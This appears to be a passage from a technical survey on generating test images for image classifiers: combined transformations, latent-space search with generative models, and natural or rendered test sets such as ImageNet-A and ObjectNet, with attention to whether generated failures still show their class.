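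Hu and colleagues applied the requirements to 13 trained classifiers and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed. Their limit is the best-founded of those described here because it uses evidence from people instead of a guess about whether the label is preserved. However, the numbers come from recognising cars, and telling two similar dog breeds apart probably takes more detail. The requirements also apply to averages over many images, so an individual image within the limit may be unreadable. The VIF measure suits changes such as blur, noise and lighting, and the researchers do not claim that it works for every transformation.

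### Several changes at once

Real photographs often combine several problems, such as rain, poor light and a moving camera. DeepTest applied transformations two at a time and, if the altered image activated neurons that earlier images had not, kept it for further changes. Starting from 100 seed images, this raised one network's neuron coverage from 46% to 88%.

Stacking transformations can destroy an image even if each is harmless by itself, because each removes information that the others left intact. Limiting each transformation separately can't prevent this. For example, a vertical white line one pixel wide might have a brightness of 200 on a black background. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a five-by-five square lowers the line's brightness to 40, and cutting the contrast to a quarter lowers it to 50. Random noise of up to 20 leaves the line easy to see in the original, the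 blurred or the faded image. But blur and reduced contrast together lower the brightness to 10, and the same noise then hides the line.

TestifAI, the tool that Arif and colleagues built, estimates how well a classifier performs on such combinations without testing all of them. The tester chooses the transformations and gives each one a severity from 0 to 5. With three transformations, there are 6³ = 216 combinations. One leaves the image unaltered, 15 use a single transformation, 75 use two and 125 use all three. TestifAI tests the classifier on the 91 that use at most two transformations and predicts the results for the other 125.

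The robustness score for each combination of changes is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly. If the scores for three separate changes are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the changes act independently, the expected score for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Because changes often interact, TestifAI trains a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on the results for single changes and pairs, and uses it to predict the scores for the other combinations instead of relying on multiplication.

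Across four image tasks and one language task, the predictions for groups of combinations were mostly close to the measured scores. In the hardest group, where all three changes had a severity of at least 3, the largest error was 0.109. Skipping the three-way combinations cut the number of classifier runs by 58%, and also stopping early once a score had settled cut it by up to 83%.

A classifier's low score on images with several combined changes doesn't show whether it failed on readable images or the changes made them unreadable. Arif and colleagues show examples in which combined changes make an image unidentifiable, and note that combining changes can have a different effect from making one change more severe. They leave the choice of transformations to experts and suggest realism scores as a further filter. Discarding all severe combinations would be a mistake, because bad weather and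 a poor sensor sometimes occur together.

### Redrawing the image from a description

Altering pixels, by whatever rule, can leave marks that no pen would make. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, avoid this by changing the shape of a digit instead. Their generator, DeepJanus, works as follows:

1. A tracing program reduces the MNIST image to pure black and white, removes specks and smooths the outline.
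2. It describes the outline as a series of Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and two control points that determine how it bends.
3. DeepJanus moves some of these points slightly.
4. A graphics library draws the new outline as a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels.

Smooth curves keep the strokes looking handwritten after small changes. DeepJanus also searches for pairs of similar images, one that the classifier labels correctly and one that it gets wrong. Riccio and Tonella call the set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours. They reason that a misclassified image is more likely to be valid if it closely resembles a correctly labelled one than if it was found far from the seed. The search uses an evolutionary algorithm that rewards pairs whose members are close together and on opposite sides of the point of failure. It also favours pairs unlike those already found,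 so that the results don't cluster around one weakness.

Representing a digit as curves does not guarantee that a 5 is still a 5 after DeepJanus bends it. In an example from the paper, a poorly trained classifier fails on digits that are still obvious fives, while a well-trained one fails only on digits that have been bent much further. The upper part of one of these has closed into a circle, so it could pass for a 9, and another no longer resembles any digit.

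It is a good sign if a classifier starts to fail only when images have been altered so much that people also struggle with them. However, an unfiltered list of failures becomes less trustworthy as the classifier improves. The generator has to change an image more to make a better classifier fail, and each extra change makes the label carried over from the original image more likely to be wrong. Two classifiers with 100 recorded failures each may therefore differ greatly in how many genuine errors they made.

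Riccio and Tonella also used DeepJanus to generate roads for a simulated self-driving car. They could judge whether the road shapes were valid by comparing them with American guidelines for highway design, whereas for the digits they had to ask people.

The method also depends on having a good description to edit. A digit consists of a few strokes, and a road in a simulator is already a list of points. But a photograph of a dog has fur, shadows and a background that no short set of curves will reproduce.

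## Producing new images with generative models

When nobody can write a usable description of an image by hand, a program can learn one from examples. A generative model is a neural network that produces new images resembling its training images. It makes each image from a list of numbers called a latent vector, and the latent space is the set of all possible latent vectors. A test generator can change the vector and use the model to generate an image from the result. One small change to the vector may alter a digit's slant or a dog's pose, which would otherwise require coordinated changes to hundreds of pixels.

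### From latent numbers to an image

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, and the decoder redraws the image from it. For each latent number, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the model draws the number at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread. Training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + KL divergence

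The reconstruction error measures how much the redrawn image differs from the original. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's bell curve departs from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1. For a single latent number with mean μ and spread σ, it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. This term keeps the encoder from scattering the training images across distant points with nothing meaningful between them. The images lie close together instead, and a point between two fives usually decodes to another five.

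A generative adversarial network (GAN) also consists of two networks. The generator turns a random latent vector into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. They train together, so the generator has to produce more convincing images as the discriminator improves. A conditional GAN takes a label as well as a vector, so a tester can use it to generate a 5. According to Maryam and colleagues, GANs often produce more realistic images than VAEs but are harder to train, and a generator may end up producing only a few kinds of image.

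Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to images in many small steps and teaching a network to reverse the process. To produce a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, a widely used example, removes the noise from a latent vector, which a decoder then turns into an image. It also takes a prompt, a written description of the desired image.

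Latent vectors vary greatly in length. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, Maryam and colleagues used a GAN with 100 latent numbers, a VAE with 400 and a version of Stable Diffusion with 16,384. The diffusion model's vector has far more numbers than an MNIST image has pixels, and is compact only compared with a large colour photograph.

### Searching for a failure

Maryam and colleagues built a test generator that searches the latent space of any of these models. It scores each image by the gap described earlier, between the expected label's score and the highest other score. The search is a genetic algorithm:

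1. It starts from a latent vector whose image the classifier labels as expected. For a VAE, this vector comes from encoding a labelled test image. For a GAN or a diffusion model, it is a random vector, and the expected label is the class the tester asked for.
2. It makes 25 altered copies of the vector z by adding random noise: z_new = z + δ · ε, where ε is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve and δ is the step size.
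3. It generates the 25 images and computes the gap for each. If any gap is below zero, it saves the image with the lowest gap and stops.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the ten vectors with the lowest gaps and creates new ones to replace the rest. Each new vector joins the beginning of one kept vector to the end of another, with fresh noise added.
5. It moves any number that falls outside the model's observed range back to the edge of that range, then returns to step 3.

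If a round brings no improvement, the step size doubles, which helps the search leave a dead end. The search stops after 250 rounds if it has not succeeded.

The table below follows a smaller search, with two latent numbers, four vectors per round and two survivors. The seed image shows a 5. (All the values are invented.)

| Round | Latent vector | Score for 5 | Score for 6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
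| Seed | (0.40, −1.10) | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 1 | (0.62, −1.05) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 1 | (0.31, −1.28) | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 1 | (0.45, −0.88) | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (0.20, −1.15) | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 2 | (0.78, −0.70) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 2 | (0.50, −0.97) | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 3 | (0.80, −0.85) | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 3 | (0.66, −0.49) | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.14 |

In round 1, the vectors with gaps of 0.71 and 0.82 survive. Combining the first number of (0.62, −1.05) with the second number of (0.45, −0.88) gives (0.62, −0.88), and adding noise changes this to (0.78, −0.70). This new vector has a gap of 0.19, so it survives round 2 along with the vector whose gap is 0.71. In round 3, one of their offspring has a gap of −0.14. The classifier now returns 6 for the image made from that vector, and the search saves the image as a failure.

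### Three variations

In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) used a simpler search in the latent space of a VAE. Their program adds a random amount to one latent number, keeps the change if the score improves, and moves on to the next number. To check whether the latent space helps, they ran the same kind of search directly on pixels. Both searches reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced an image with no overall structure, while the latent search produced one that looked like a digit.

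SINVAD can also look for images on the border between two classes, where the right label is unclear even to people, so misclassifying one is weak evidence against a classifier. Kang and colleagues also used the search to find pairs of classes that a classifier is likely to confuse, by measuring how often the search could make an image of one class receive the label of the other. When they deliberately mixed up some training labels, this method revealed the problem sooner than the standard test images did. However, the search also tended to succeed more often for similar classes, so a high rate for 4 and 9 may reflect the shapes of the digits more than a fault in the classifier.

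Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to find faults that small pixel changes cannot reveal. For example, a classifier might tell castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. No barely visible change to the pixels clears a cloudy sky, so a test limited to such changes would miss the fault. Their method, known as Feature Perturbations, asks a conditional GAN called BigGAN for a new image of a chosen class, then changes the numbers passing between the GAN's layers. The early layers mostly control objects and their arrangement, while the later ones control edges, materials and colours. Dunn and colleagues changed only the first six of the 18 layers. If p is the list of all the changes, the method requires

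‖p‖₂ < ε

where ‖p‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes and ε is a limit that the tester sets. Starting with no changes, the method follows the gradient until the classifier returns a wrong label that the tester has chosen in advance, with a set margin over every other label.

Dunn and colleagues deliberately built faults like the castle example into classifiers, and report that their method found these faults while existing methods could not. This is a strong test because the researchers know the fault exists. In their earlier experiments, people judged that about 80% of the generated images still showed the intended class. Dunn and colleagues consider that high enough to reveal faults, which is reasonable if someone inspects the images afterwards. But an automatic count would include about one image in five whose label had changed or become doubtful.

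CIT4DNN (2024), by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, aims to produce rare images rather than search for failures. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) describes it as applying combinatorial testing to the latent space of a VAE. Combinatorial testing covers every combination of settings within small groups of variables, because covering every combination of all the variables would take too long. As a simplified example, if a latent vector has ten numbers and the tester divides the range of each into four bands, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations of bands. Testing the numbers in pairs leaves only 45 × 16 = 720 combinations to cover, and each image covers 45 of them.

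Such a plan reaches rare latent vectors that random sampling seldom does. If the latent numbers follow a standard bell curve, two chosen numbers both lie more than 2 from zero only about once in 480 random draws. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* criticises CIT4DNN for not targeting the classifier's weaknesses, since rare images may not expose any, but a search for failures can miss rare images altogether. The greater concern is that the decoder was trained on few examples near these rare vectors, so the images it produces from them may be less reliable.

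### When a 5 becomes a real 6

In the worked example, the search ended when the classifier returned 6. If the second latent number controls how far the lower curve of the digit closes, raising it from −1.10 to −0.49 could have closed the curve completely and produced a good 6. In that case, the classifier is right and the saved failure is a false alarm.

The property that makes latent search useful also creates this danger. A VAE maps all its training images into one continuous space, so there may be a path from a 5 to a 6 on which every image looks like a plausible digit. Pixel changes, by contrast, usually damage a 5 long before they produce a 6. The score increases the danger because a good classifier gives a high score for 6 to images that really look like a 6, so drawing a better 6 reliably lowers the gap.

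Limiting the latent numbers doesn't prevent a generated image from changing class. Maryam and colleagues keep every number within the range observed for the whole model, but in a VAE trained on MNIST that range includes all ten digits. Conditioning a GAN on the label 5, or writing "5" in a diffusion model's prompt, makes such a change less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Comparing the three kinds of model

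To measure how often the class changes, Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with all three kinds of model on five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza". For each of the 15 combinations of model and task, they produced 100 starting images and kept the ones that the classifier labelled as expected. They then ran the search with a starting step of 1/10,000 of the range of the latent numbers, and again with a starting step ten times larger.

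The researchers recruited 364 people online to judge the generated images. Two people viewed each image and either chose the class it showed or said that it didn't belong to the task. For ImageNet, participants chose from a shorter list that included the expected class and the labels the classifier returned most often. The researchers excluded images when the two people disagreed about validity. They didn't use autoencoder-based software to judge validity because it checks only whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it still shows the expected class.

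For each step size, the table lists the number of recorded failures, how many of them were judged valid by people, and how many of the valid ones still showed the expected class.

| Task | Model | Usable seeds | Small step | Large step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 4 / 2 / 2 | 99 / 73 / 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 99 | 8 / 6 / 5 | 96 / 67 / 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 44 / 20 / 6 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
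| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 33 / 17 / 7 | 66 / 26 / 8 |
| SVHN | GAN | 84 | 36 / 11 / 5 | 83 / 30 / 15 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 66 / 26 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 32 / 17 / 5 | 39 / 12 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 46 / 21 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 78 / 47 / 29 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 / 11 / 9 | 14 / 14 / 9 |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 85 / 63 / 23 | 85 / 71 / 23 |
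| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 86 / 79 / 39 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 / 23 / 21 | 25 / 20 / 15 |
| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 87 / 77 / 36 | 99 / 86 / 44 |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 71 / 70 / 65 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

The searches recorded 1,819 failures in total. People judged 1,177 of these images (65%) valid, but only 634 (35%) still showed the expected class. The raw count is therefore almost three times the number of failures that passed the human check. Some of the images the two judges disagreed on may have been fair tests, so the true share could be somewhat higher than 35%.

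Counting failures also gives a misleading ranking of the models. With the large step on SVHN, the diffusion model caused the most failures, 95, but only four of those images kept their class, the fewest of the three models. The GAN caused 83 failures, and 15 of those images kept their class.

Diffusion models did much better on more varied images. With the large step on CIFAR-10, 37 of the diffusion model's failures kept their class, against five for the GAN and four for the VAE. (The paper's text reports an advantage over the GAN of up to 32 times, but its results table gives 37 against 5.) The VAE's high percentages for the ImageNet classes are less impressive than they look, because it produced only 14 usable teddy bears and 25 usable pizzas. The diffusion model also had the advantage of pretraining, because Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned an existing version of Stable Diffusion but trained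 the VAEs and most of the GANs from scratch on each dataset. The comparison is therefore useful to someone choosing among available models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that, across all the models, larger steps made images less valid or changed their class more often. The totals are mostly consistent with this: 38% of the failures from the small step kept their class, compared with 33% from the large step. But the drop was much larger for the diffusion model on SVHN, where 15 of 66 failures kept their class with the small step and four of 95 did with the large step.

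Diffusion models are also slow. With the large step on MNIST, the diffusion model needed an average of 27 rounds to find a failure and the VAE needed 63, but the diffusion model took 961 milliseconds to generate each image and the VAE took 0.27. At 25 images per round, that is about 11 minutes of image generation per failure for the diffusion model and less than half a second for the VAE. On MNIST, the diffusion model also produced fewer images that kept their class than the VAE did.

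With the large step, only 27% of BigGAN's teddy bear failures and 44% of its pizza failures were valid and kept their class, far below the 80% that Dunn and colleagues reported for Feature Perturbations. One likely reason is that Dunn and colleagues limited the total change from the starting image, while Maryam and colleagues limited only the range of each latent number. The studies also used different searches and questions, so the different limits may not explain the whole gap.

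### Pulling images towards the average

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested a remedy called truncation, which moves a latent vector towards the model's average vector:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the original vector, w̄ is the average and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. If a latent number is 2.0 and its average is 0, then ψ = 0.6 reduces it to 1.2. The image becomes more typical, and a set of such images becomes less varied.

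The researchers applied truncation to a generator called Mimicry, which uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN. Mimicry takes a vector for the expected class and mixes in part of a vector for a rival class until the classifier changes its answer. This makes a change of class especially likely, because the search moves directly towards another class. For each setting, the researchers collected 25 images that changed the classifier's answer. Two assessors then decided whether each image was a valid example of the original class and settled disagreements by discussion.

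On MNIST, the assessors accepted 11 of 25 images (44%) without truncation and 20 (80%) with ψ = 0.6. Acceptance didn't rise steadily as ψ fell, with 16 images accepted at 0.8, 14 at 0.7 and 17 at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17 at ψ = 0.6, but with so few images the difference could easily be chance. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, had little room for improvement because the assessors had accepted 23 of 25 images without truncation. The MNIST result is encouraging, but it comes from choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results. The images also became less varied, as their average difference on a scale of visual similarity fell from 0.194 to 0.152.

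An adaptive version lowers ψ only as far as each starting image requires. It produced 15 accepted MNIST images from 161 starting vectors, or about one for every 11. The fixed setting of 0.6 needed 23 vectors per accepted image, and the untruncated search needed 46.

Merabishvili and colleagues also used truncation alone as a search method, lowering ψ until the classifier's prediction changed. In one case, the classifier gave the original image the expected label, but the assessors rejected the image. At ψ = 0.55, the assessors accepted the image, but the classifier misclassified it. A failure like this is harder to dismiss as a reaction to a strange image, because lowering ψ had made the image more typical.

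### Keeping the change small

Another approach penalises the search for moving far from the starting image. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, do this with a generator called HyNeA, which attaches an extra network to a diffusion model. The original model stays unchanged, and the extra network is trained separately for every test image. Training minimises the sum of the pixel distance from the starting image and a measure of how far the classifier is from returning a chosen wrong label. Because HyNeA uses gradients, it needed about 17 to 25 runs of the classifier per ImageNet test, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry.

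Weissl and colleagues asked people how realistic each image looked and whether it still contained an object of the original class, with "unsure" as a possible answer. Their table lists the generator of Maryam and colleagues as GIFTbench.

| Generator | Label preservation | Realism (0 to 1) | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 0.787 | 0.750 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 0.463 | 0.438 | 7.5% |
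| Mimicry | 0.287 | 0.388 | 7.5% |

The study was small, with 20 valid sets of answers divided between two batches of images. Agreement between participants was only fair, at 0.336, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each batch had ten images from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench, so GIFTbench's score of 0.463 rests on four images of teddy bears and pizzas. In Maryam and colleagues' much larger sample, about two thirds of the diffusion model's failures on those two classes were valid and kept their class.

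The wording of the question also matters. Weissl and colleagues named the class and asked whether it was present, Merabishvili and colleagues asked a similar question, and Maryam and colleagues had people choose from a list. Naming the class may make people more willing to see it in a doubtful image, so the percentages from the three studies aren't directly comparable.

HyNeA's advantage over Mimicry is large enough to suggest that penalising change helps. However, the penalty also keeps images near their starting points, which limits the freedom that latent search was meant to provide. HyNeA partly compensates by starting from new images instead of a fixed test set.

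### Removing images that have left their class

A tester can also let the class change in some images and filter those out before testing. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, did this when they built a fixed set of 192,168 images covering 100 ImageNet classes. They applied 14 changes to images from Stable Diffusion, including heavy snow, fog, cartoon style and pencil sketch. For every class and change, they trained a small set of adjustments to the diffusion model's weights, which works like a slider:

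new weights = original weights + s · adjustments

A larger s gives a stronger effect, such as deeper snow. The slider is inactive during the first quarter of the noise-removal steps, which helps preserve the layout and shape of the object.

Strong settings can still produce images that no longer show their class. Dünkel and colleagues checked snow and cartoon images by automatically accepting the easy ones and having two people label each of the rest. At s = 0.5, 2,955 of 2,966 images still counted as showing their class. The number fell to 2,740 at s = 1.5 and 2,110 at s = 2.5. Without a filter to remove images that have lost their class, accuracy would therefore fall as s increased even if the classifier recognised every object that was still visible.

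The filter makes four comparisons for each altered image. Two use CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. The text is "a picture of a" followed by the class name in one comparison and the name of the change in the other. The remaining two compare the altered image with the original, one using CLIP and the other using a second network, DINOv2. The filter removes an image if at least two comparisons flag it. Neither network was trained on ImageNet, which reduces the risk that the filter shares the tested classifiers' blind spots.

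On the labelled images, the filter removed 88% of those that had left their class and 12% of those that had not. An earlier filter that relied only on matching images to text with CLIP removed 90% and 36% respectively. The valid images that the filter removes tend to be difficult ones, so losing many of them makes classifiers look more robust than they are. With the earlier filter, the measured loss of accuracy was smaller than on the images that people had labelled.

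In a final check of 300 images from the finished set, people found three that no longer showed their class. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 1,900 such images. This error is small compared with the score differences between many classifiers, but it could matter when two classifiers score almost the same.

The sliders also show when a classifier starts to fail, and the ranking of classifiers can depend on the setting. One network, ViT, was more accurate than its rivals on images with a slight painting style but less accurate when the style was strong. For cartoons, many failures began at s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have started to return "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. They also warn that a slider may change more than its name implies, because snow, for example, may often appear with other features in the diffusion model's training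 data. A failure on a snowy image therefore isn't always caused by the snow.

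## Collecting photographs and rendering scenes that classifiers get wrong

A tester can search existing photographs for ones that a classifier gets wrong, or pay people to take new ones, instead of altering or generating images. The tester can also render images, which means drawing a three-dimensional computer model of an object from any chosen angle. In each case the label comes from knowing what is in front of the real or virtual camera, so no change to the pixels can have turned one class into another.

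### ImageNet-A: photographs that one network misread

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a test set called ImageNet-A from photographs that a widely used network, ResNet-50, got wrong. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out those that tend to overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". They also wanted every error to be a gross one, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a mix-up between two similar breeds of terrier. They then worked as follows:

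1. They downloaded photographs for each class from sites including iNaturalist and Flickr, relying on the labels and tags that users had added.
2. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers discarded the photograph if any crop received the right label, or if either network gave the right label a score above 15%.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of each confusion between two classes, so that no single kind of error filled the set.
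4. They picked out by hand photographs that were clear and showed only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. The network filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers selected 80 of those. The finished set has 7,500 photographs across all classes.

Classifiers usually score at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, and DeiT-base, a larger network of a newer type, scored 28.2%. The researchers estimated their own graduate students' accuracy at about 90%.

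ImageNet-A shows that these networks fail on some clear photographs, which no generated image can show, but it is much weaker evidence about why they fail. Networks labelled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that networks rely too much on backgrounds, for example by associating wood with nails and snow with shovels. But a found photograph differs from the training images in many ways at once, and nobody can change only one of them to test whether it caused the error.

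### Why a score on chosen failures is misleading

ImageNet-A was built using two copies of ResNet-50 to filter out photographs the network classified correctly, so a newly trained copy's score of 2.17% doesn't mean that ResNet-50 misreads 98% of unusual photographs. For dragonflies, this filter alone discarded 89% of the downloads, and about one photograph in 1,000 made the final selection. The new copy probably scored above zero only because its errors differed slightly from those of the two copies used as the filter.

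Choosing images by one model's failures also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose three classifiers label the same 10,000 photographs, and a tester makes a test set from the 1,000 that classifier A gets wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

| Classifier | Errors in all 10,000 | Overall accuracy | Errors in A's 1,000 failures | Accuracy on A's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 0% |
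| B | 1,000 | 90% | 300 | 70% |
| C | 2,000 | 80% | 250 | 75% |

A and B are equally accurate overall, but on a test set built from A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 70%. C makes twice as many mistakes overall as either of them, yet it scores highest on this test set because few of its mistakes are the same as A's. If the tester had used B's failures instead, B would have scored 0% and A 70%.

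In practice, the networks of 2019 made many of the same mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, they would have labelled most of ImageNet-A correctly, as B and C do in the example. Instead, AlexNet scored 1.77% and DenseNet-121 about 2%, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the networks shared weaknesses. A later model could still score higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A just by failing on different photographs.

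### ObjectNet: photographs taken to instructions

This bias disappears if the tester decides what to photograph without consulting a model. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. Instructions on each worker's phone specified the object, one of four kinds of room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. The phone also showed an animated block in the required pose, and the worker aligned the object with it. The instructions were random, so a chair might lie on its side in a washroom, and a network could not rely on chairs standing upright in living rooms.

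Workers took 95,824 photographs, of which the researchers kept 50,000. In 23% of the photographs, the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object, and another 10% showed the wrong room. The checkers were told to reject only clear violations, so that they wouldn't remove images merely for being hard.

ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's photographs. One of them, ResNet-152, labelled 29% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly. Retraining its last layer on 64 ObjectNet photographs per class raised that only to 50%. Seven people named the objects in the photographs correctly about 95% of the time.

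Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the room, viewpoint and rotation. On average, accuracy for a class was about 15 points higher in its best room than in its worst. The gap was also about 15 points for viewpoints, and about 20 for rotations.

Ranking settings by their results exaggerates these gaps. An average class has about 160 photographs. If these were split evenly among the four rooms and the network's true accuracy were 29% in every room, chance alone would put the best and worst rooms about 15 points apart on average. The effect is smaller for very easy and very hard classes, but it could account for much of the reported difference. The overall drop doesn't depend on this ranking, though how much of it each property causes remains uncertain.

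### Rendered objects in unusual poses

A renderer can change one property of a scene and keep the rest fixed. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept 30 that looked realistic and that the Inception-v3 network recognised well. All 30 belonged to ImageNet classes found in traffic, such as "school bus" and "fire engine". The network correctly labelled 83.23% of images showing the objects from 36 ordinary views each. The researchers then rendered the objects in random positions and rotations against a plain background. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of these images correctly.

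The 97% failure rate covers every random pose, whether or not a person could name the object in it, so it is not a rate of genuine errors. Alcorn and colleagues call assigning an arbitrary pose to a class "an ill-posed task". The search also varied the object's distance from the camera, and the correct labels were concentrated among the nearer objects.

A second experiment gives better evidence of such errors. The researchers started from poses that the network labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time. A rotation of 8 to 10 degrees was typically enough to cause a mistake, as was a sideways shift of two pixels. People can usually still recognise a bus after it has been turned by 8 degrees. Since the object, lighting and background stayed the same, the change of pose must have caused the error.

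Other networks also misclassified these poses. AlexNet failed on 99.9% of a sample that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. This is weak evidence that errors carry over from one network to another, because AlexNet also failed on 99.67% of random poses of the same objects.

To connect the renderings to real scenes, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, which show that the failures also occur outside the simulator. They then posed their 3D models to match the photographs, to test whether the pose explained the errors. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renderings that matched photographs of unusual views, which suggests that the pose alone was enough to cause the failure. It correctly labelled about 45% of the renderings that matched photographs resembling ordinary ImageNet pictures, so something other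 than the pose probably caused many of the errors on those photographs.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, then asked both people and models to choose between the correct label and one wrong label. People with unlimited time labelled 98.9% of the rotated objects correctly. Five image networks averaged 99.6% on the upright objects and 67.1% on the rotated ones.

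This experiment also provides a measured example of selection. The researchers used a network called EfficientNet to choose the rotated images: 51 that it labelled correctly and 45 that it misread. The other five networks scored 80.0% on the first group and 54.2% on the second. EfficientNet misreads only about 14.5% of random poses, so the set contains far too many of its failures. Weighting the two scores by how often each kind of pose occurs gives

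0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% ≈ 76%

instead of the reported 67.1%. By this rough estimate, selection made the networks look about nine points worse than they were. People were still far ahead, and Ollikka and colleagues report the two groups separately for this reason.

Choosing between two labels is easier than choosing from the full list. For one image, the two labels were stretcher and matchstick. Someone who couldn't have named the rotated stretcher might still have ruled out the matchstick, so a correct choice is weaker evidence that the image is valid than a confident label from the full list.

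### What newer models score

The original ImageNet-A and ObjectNet scores are now out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 5.4 billion web images and their accompanying text. The model picks the class whose name best matches the image, which is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. Its largest version scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A and 88.2% on the 113 shared ObjectNet classes. SigLIP 2, a model of the same kind, scored 90.5% and 88.0%.

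The newest models of 2024 already did well on rotated objects, although results varied widely. In Ollikka and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. These models accept text as well as images, so they could process the two labels together with the picture.

| Test | Earlier networks | Newer model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 2.17% (ResNet-50) | 92.6% (Perception Encoder, 2025) | about 90% |
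| ObjectNet, 113 classes | 29% (ResNet-152) | 88.2% (Perception Encoder, 2025) | about 95% |
| Rotated objects, two choices | 67.1% (average of five) | 97.7% (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024) | 98.9% |

The testing method affects these scores. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a model that learned from images without labels. After its developers trained only a final layer on ImageNet's labelled photographs, the model scored 86.9% on ImageNet-A and 79.0% on ObjectNet. The Perception Encoder model scored 89.0% and 80.2% with the same method, and its ObjectNet score was eight points lower than in the zero-shot test. *IronViT* (2026) compares several recent models and finds that Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 still have the best average zero-shot scores over ImageNet and four variants, including ImageNet-A.

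A score of 92.6% on ImageNet-A doesn't show that the model recognizes objects better than people do. The human figure is a rough estimate from the students who built the set. The usual scoring also ignores models' outputs for ImageNet's other 800 classes, as *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) explains, which makes the task easier for them. The billions of web images used for training may also have included some of the photographs.

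ObjectNet provides better evidence of progress. The objects and poses in its photographs were chosen without regard to any model's failures, so newer models can't have gained merely by having different weaknesses from ResNet-50. The photographs were also new when the researchers released them. The researchers banned training on them in the terms of use and put a one-pixel red border around every image so that anyone could recognise a copy in a training set.

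The higher scores also mean that these sets now contain few corner cases for the strongest models. A tester could collect new photographs and keep the ones that a current model misclassifies, but the resulting set would be biased against that model, as ImageNet-A was against ResNet-50.

### Real photographs that make bad tests

A real photograph can be an invalid input, as a photograph of a car is for an animal classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues also built ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images that ResNet-50 labelled confidently although they showed nothing on ImageNet's list of classes. Some show Tyrannosaurus, which isn't on the list but looks like the ImageNet class "triceratops". Such images should be used to test whether a classifier rejects inputs that belong to none of its classes.

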